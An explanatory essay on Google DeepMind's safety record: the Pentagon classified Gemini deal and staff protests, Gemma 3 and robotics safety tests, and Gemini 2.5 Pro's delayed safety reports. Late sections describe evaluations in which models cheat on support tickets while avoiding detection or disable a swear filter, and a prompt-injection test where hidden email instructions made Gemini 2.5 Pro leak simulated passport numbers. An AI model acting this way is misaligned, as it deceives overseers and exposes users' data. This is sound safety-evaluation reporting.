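Hassabis was gloomier, telling Axios that the more AI development becomes a race, the harder it is to keep the technology safe. He said rules would work only if most countries accepted them, and he saw less cooperation than before, with climate policy as a discouraging precedent. He also worried about how to stop "bad actors" from repurposing openly released models, a problem he expected to grow as AI systems became able to act on their own.

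The summit's end supported his pessimism. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration, which dozens of other countries signed, including China. The British government complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. J. D. Vance, the American vice president, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The declaration had no enforceable commitments, so their refusal did not free Google from any obligation. But Google is based in the United States and DeepMind in Britain, and neither government looked likely to turn the companies' voluntary promises into law soon.

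Hassabis's warning is also in tension with the post he had signed a week earlier, which gave the race as a reason for Google to loosen its own limits. When several companies reason this way, the race gets worse. It is still consistent to think that a race is dangerous and that, if there is one, democracies should win it.

### The Pentagon agreements

Google's military business grew quickly after the change. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google and three other AI companies. In December it launched GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work, with Gemini as its first model. In January 2026 it gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use", according to Turner.

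Anthropic refused to give up its contractual bans on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In response, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with other military contractors, and Anthropic sued. Google therefore knew that refusing could cost it business.

In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after its entry had already advanced. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg saw records that referred to an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. So the case-by-case weighing that Hassabis described did sometimes stop a weapons project, even without a written ban.

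Two months later Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Such networks handle work that includes mission planning and weapons targeting, as Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) explains. Google has not published the contract. According to press reports, it has these terms:

- The system is not meant for mass surveillance within the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight, and "should not be used for" either.
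- Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) reports legal experts' view that the first of these imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI thought OpenAI's contract at least seemed to guarantee that the government would not use OpenAI's models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, but he found no such guarantee in Google's. He cautioned that OpenAI had disclosed only part of its contract and that other clauses might undo the guarantee.

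Google defended the agreement by saying it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of firms that support national security, according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). It also described providing access to its commercial models through an API as a responsible approach. An API lets customers' software send requests to a model. Turner thinks Google's description is misleading. Companies can usually monitor what passes through an API, but he suspects that the classified version runs on isolated military servers, where Google would see nothing.

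### Protests and resignations

By late February, as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic, about 250 employees had signed a petition that Turner organised. It asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that crossed the same red lines. Turner also drafted 25 pages of rules for military contracts, which would have required human control over each use of force and barred AI profiling of people not already under investigation. He sent them to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. Their junior colleagues reviewed the draft, but the senior staff never gave Turner an assessment.

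On 27 April about 600 employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The signatories argued that refusal was "the only way to guarantee" that people would not associate Google with harmful uses. Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

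In 2018, a petition with thousands of signatures, followed by resignations, led Google to end its part in Project Maven. This time the letter reached about a thousand signatures, and Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining position and that Google had since shut down many of the internal mailing lists they used to organise. In May, DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise over the military contracts (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

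Turner left on 9 June. He argues that the deal also appears to break the 2018 pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, which Google DeepMind and Hassabis both signed, because Google now supplies its best AI to a military that wants such weapons, and Google has given up the power to refuse. Whether it does depends on what counts as "support" under the pledge. Selling a general-purpose model is very different from building a weapon, and one DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that today's language models are too large and slow to run on a drone. But the signatories also promised not to support the *use* of such weapons, and Google can no longer ensure that it keeps that promise.

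Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned in October. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing electricity through power grids more efficiently. In Biddle (2026), *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, she says she left because of Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. She stopped working the day after Google announced the classified deal, using sick leave and holiday. In her farewell letter she wrote that she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive impact on society".

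The resignations did not change the contract, but the dispute seems to have helped delay Gemini 3.5 Pro. Company sources told Axios in August that low morale was part of the reason the model was months late.

### Would the 2018 Principles have forbidden the classified deal?

On a narrow reading, they would not. The weapons clause covered weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, and Gemini is a general-purpose model that the Pentagon can use to summarise documents or plan deliveries. Pichai had expressly allowed other military work. Google's cloud division also conceded in a 2018 post about the Principles that "we can not control all downstream uses of our technology". On this view, Google would have broken its promise only by building something for a weapon, the kind of project it abandoned in the drone contest.

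Google's conduct in 2018 suggests a broader reading. That October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion that would also have involved classified data. Google said that it lacked some of the government certifications and that it "couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI principles", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race*. The certification problem may have mattered more, but four months after publishing the Principles, Google publicly gave uncertainty about how the military would use a general-purpose service as a reason not to sell it.

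The surveillance clause is an even bigger obstacle. It referred to international norms, whereas the 2026 contract allows anything lawful for the US government. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies can lawfully buy people's data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. The contract's non-binding sentence covers only domestic surveillance, so it leaves out people in other countries.

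The 2018 text probably allowed Google to sell Gemini for classified work, but probably not while agreeing to adjust safety filters at the customer's request and giving up any veto. Those terms are hard to reconcile with the 2018 promise to "work to limit potentially harmful or abusive applications", and even with the 2025 Principles, which still require Google to weigh benefits against risks and provide appropriate human oversight. Turner points out that Google can't weigh the benefits and risks of uses it will never hear about.

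## March 2025: Gemma 3, Gemini Robotics and Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 12 March Google DeepMind released Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models, and announced Gemini Robotics, which controls robots. Both came with technical reports that included safety results. On 25 March Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable model than Gemma 3, without any safety results.

### Gemma 3

Gemma 3 comes in four sizes, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters (weights), and is small enough to run on consumer hardware. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that human raters found few violations of Google's content policies in the models' answers to a large number of artificial hostile requests. Google also tested the models with multiple-choice questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and concluded that their knowledge was "low" but gave no scores.

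*Gemma 2* (2024) reports that Google also tested the previous generation for hacking ability. For Gemma 3 it chose a "streamlined" set of tests, reasoning that thorough testing of a more capable model often gives enough assurance about weaker ones. This is reasonable for the model as released, but anyone can retrain an open-weight model, and Google describes no test of what a retrained Gemma 3 could do.

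Google acknowledged that releasing weights is irreversible, but argued that the release would have a "negligible" effect on overall risk because larger and more powerful open models were already available. That was plausible in March 2025, when anyone could download DeepSeek's much larger R1. However, if every developer reasons this way, total risk can keep growing while each considers its own contribution tiny. Google has since promised more, writing in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models".

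### Gemini Robotics

In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google introduced one model that interprets scenes and another that directly controls a robot's movements. Content filters alone can't make such models safe, because an innocent-sounding instruction can be dangerous in some physical settings.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) built the ASIMOV dataset to measure whether models understand this, and described it in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. For some questions, they started with images of real homes and offices. An AI model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw, and an image generator edited the picture. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene. Other questions were based on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. People labelled a sample of the questions. In one question, a robot chef is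 told to leave the kitchen with the stove on, and the model has to judge whether this is undesirable.

A *robot constitution* is a set of safety rules in ordinary language that developers put at the start of the model's prompt. The team generated constitutions from the dangerous scenes and tested them on Gemini 1.5 Pro, measuring how often it agreed with the human labels:

| Constitution | Normal prompt | Prompt telling the model to swap good and bad | Average |
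|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Most of the improvement is under the hostile prompt, which still included an instruction to obey any constitution the model had, so the comparison favours constitutions. The best constitution is also about 300,000 characters long, which would slow a robot down. The questions test a model's judgement of a scene, not what a robot would do in it.

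### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

*Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025) introduced "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental" on 25 March as Google's most intelligent model. It went straight to first place on LMArena, a leaderboard based on which of two models' answers people prefer. It also scored 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts in many subjects, while the best rival in Google's comparison scored 14%. But it trailed on some benchmarks, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 63.8% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.3%.

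Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead was brief. By 9 May, Google's own comparison showed OpenAI's new o3 ahead on Humanity's Last Exam and on several tests of mathematics and programming. Google has since released the Gemini 3 models and Gemini 4, and as of December 2026 Gemini 2.5 Pro is far behind the best models.

Kavukcuoglu's post did not mention safety. Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, pointed this out the same week and called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". The safety evidence came out gradually over the next twelve weeks:

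| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google opens the experimental version to developers and to paying users of the Gemini app |
| 29 March | Free users of the app get access |
| 2 April | A Google DeepMind spokesperson tells Fortune that a safety report is "forthcoming" |
| 4 April | Google starts selling wider access to developers and calls the model a "preview" |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card with no dangerous-capability results |
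| Late April | Google adds those results to the card |
| 6–9 May | Google releases an updated preview version and revises the card again |
| 17 June | The model reaches general availability, and Google publishes a full technical report |
| 29 August | Sixty British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments |

The first edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) listed Frontier Safety Framework tests among the evaluations Google had carried out, but left out their results. It gave figures for ordinary content safety, such as a violation rate for text answers that was 3.6 percentage points lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's. It said a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

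Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called this documentation "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He thought Google either hadn't finished its safety tests or had a new policy of holding back the results until the model was fully released.

Google's documents don't settle which was true. In the April card, Google wrote that it had held its evaluations "prior to release". It removed those words from the 9 May edition of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) and explained instead that its tests of Gemini *2.0* had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL. The framework permits Google to rely on earlier tests, because its alert thresholds leave a margin for models built before the next round. But the new wording suggests that Google may have been relying on tests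 of an older, weaker model when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public.

### What the tests found

Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any CCL, but that it had reached the alert threshold for one of them, Cyber uplift 1. These are the main results from the technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025):

| Domain | Result | Alert threshold | CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Accurate and detailed answers, but no consistent help through the hardest steps | Not reached | Not reached |
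| Cyber | Older hacking tests: 74 of 76 easy, 11 of 13 medium and 1 of 13 hard challenges. Newer tests: 7 of 8 easy, 14 of 28 medium and 6 of 12 hard | Reached for uplift 1 | Not reached |
| Machine learning R&D | Best attempts scored 50% to 125% of the best human solutions on five research tasks | Not reached for autonomy, no dedicated test for uplift | Autonomy not reached, uplift "likely" not |
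| Deceptive alignment | Passed 2 of 5 tests of stealth and 2 of 11 tests of situational awareness | Not reached | Not reached |

The newer cyber tests cover four skills that real attackers need: gathering information, building tools, using existing tools and staying hidden. The March version had solved four of the twelve hard challenges, which are at the level of an experienced security professional. Google counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. It gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge, compared with 10 to 30 for its other models, so the improvement over earlier models is probably somewhat smaller than it looks.

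After the alert, Google said it was putting in place a response plan with more frequent cyber tests and faster work on safeguards. It repeated some of the tests on the May version and again found the model was below the CCL. This is how the framework should work, with a warning before the danger. But Google did not publish the threshold or describe the new safeguards, so outsiders can't judge how close the model was or whether the response was adequate. In May 2025 Google thought a model might reach the CCL within months. According to the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, quoted by the document-tracking site ConductAtlas, both that model and Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the CCL.

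The results on AI research are the least convincing. In the text of the May card, Google put the model's average at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance and called it "far from matching" people. A table in the same card, which Google had recalculated with METR's method, gave an average of 0.73, where 1 is the score of a good human-written solution. Google explained only in the technical report that it had set the alert threshold above human performance, because these short, self-contained tasks are unusually easy for AI. That is a sensible reason, but readers of the May card could not have known that a model might match human experts without triggering the alert.

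Google also had no test for the lower of the two research CCLs, which concerns speeding up AI progress. It inferred that the model was probably below this level because it was below the alert threshold for fully automating research. This inference is weak because a model could speed up researchers a great deal without being able to replace them.

To test for deceptive alignment, testers gave the model goals it could achieve only by getting round restrictions. In one stealth test, the model handled customer-support tickets and could close more of them by cheating, but had to avoid getting caught. A situational-awareness test might require it to find and turn off a swear-word filter so that it could write an angry email. The model attempted each of the 11 situational-awareness tests 50 times and never passed eight of them. This is decent evidence that the model couldn't seriously undermine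 human control in 2025, though it reveals little about whether the model would have been inclined to.

Google also paid unnamed outside groups to test the model. They found that it was about as capable of scheming as other models, and that its advice on chemical and biological attacks was too general to enable an attacker. But they focused on the May preview, a later version than the March release, and did not test the final version.

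### Did Google break its commitments?

Critics argued that Google had promised the White House, the G7 and the Seoul summit that it would publish this kind of evidence, and had then released its best model without it. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would accept a car or a plane whose makers planned to look into safety later. Bankston thought companies that couldn't keep these basic promises were releasing models too quickly. OpenAI had also published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks late, and in April it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report.

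Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that Google had not published a model card because the release was experimental. She said Google had already tested the model for safety and planned to publish a card when the model became generally available. The company later said it would publish a full technical report once per model family.

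The March release of Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with version 2 of Google's framework, which requires an approved safety case only before general availability, and only for a model that has reached a CCL. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not generally available until June, and by Google's account it never reached a CCL. The framework also does not require Google to publish test results. But this compliance does little to settle the dispute, because the critics were relying on other promises.

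The White House commitments are harder for Google to avoid. They cover "all new significant model public releases" that are more powerful overall than the current frontier, with no exception for experimental models. Google had called Gemini 2.5 Pro its most intelligent model, and within days anyone with the free Gemini app could use it. The model was clearly covered if "current" refers to the frontier in July 2023. If it refers to the frontier in March 2025, Google could cite the few benchmarks on which rivals did better, but that would contradict its own claim that the model "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins".

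Google's best argument is that the commitments set no deadline for publishing a report, so a three-week delay does not literally break the promise to publish one. But a report published after millions of people have started using a model can't serve the commitments' stated purpose of making products safe before release.

The April card was also incomplete by the White House standard, because it had no dangerous-capability results, no discussion of bias and no results from adversarial testing. Google added the dangerous-capability results in late April, but it published the rest only with the technical report in June, twelve weeks after the release. Some of the adversarial results would have mattered to anyone considering giving the model access to their email in March. In one test, Google hid malicious instructions in an email and had the model summarise the user's inbox. Across three methods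 of attack, the most effective hidden instructions got Gemini 2.5 Pro to send simulated passport numbers to the attacker in 31% to 64% of cases.

The Seoul commitments apply even more clearly, because they cover models that merely match the most advanced ones. They too have no exception for experimental releases and no deadline for reporting on each model, but they include the promise to explain what role outsiders play in assessing risks. Google didn't answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

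The British lawmakers raised this point in their letter, which the campaign group PauseAI organised. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to commit to a timetable for safety reports, and to disclose which outsiders test each model and when. Google told TIME that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute was among those that tested Gemini 2.5.

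Google therefore probably didn't violate the exact wording of either set of commitments by publishing late. But the most natural reading of the White House text is that the report should come out with the model or very soon after, and Google didn't do that. The experimental label is a poor excuse because it describes how finished a product is, and the risks depend on what the model can do and how many people can use it.

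### Later releases and new laws

Google's practice improved within months. In May 2025 it announced Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 2.5 Pro considers several hypotheses before answering, but held back the general release. Google said in its *Gemini 2.5* post that it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations" and to consult safety experts. Deep Think reached subscribers on 1 August, and the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated the same day. Google also published model cards on release day for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Both were previews, so a company can evidently publish a card on time before the product is finished.

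By the time of Gemini 4, safety reporting was no longer voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its strictest rules are for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When they deploy a new frontier model, or earlier, these companies must publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. That is a trivial sum for Google, but a lawsuit by the state's attorney general would embarrass the company more than criticism in a newsletter.

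The law also largely closes the "experimental" loophole. Under the law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could argue that a public experiment is a form of evaluation, but that argument would be hard to make for a model it advertises to everyone with a Gemini account.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. For models already on the market by then, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Google has signed the accompanying code of practice, which commits companies to give the EU's AI Office a detailed safety report by the time they put a model on the market, with a short extension in some cases. A free release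 can count as putting a model on the market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European report goes mainly to the regulator, and companies have to publish a summary only if needed to assess or reduce the risks. The public gets more information under Californian law, while European law gives officials more detail and allows much larger penalties. Neither law sets a common standard for how dangerous a model may be, so Google still chooses its own alert thresholds and CCLs.
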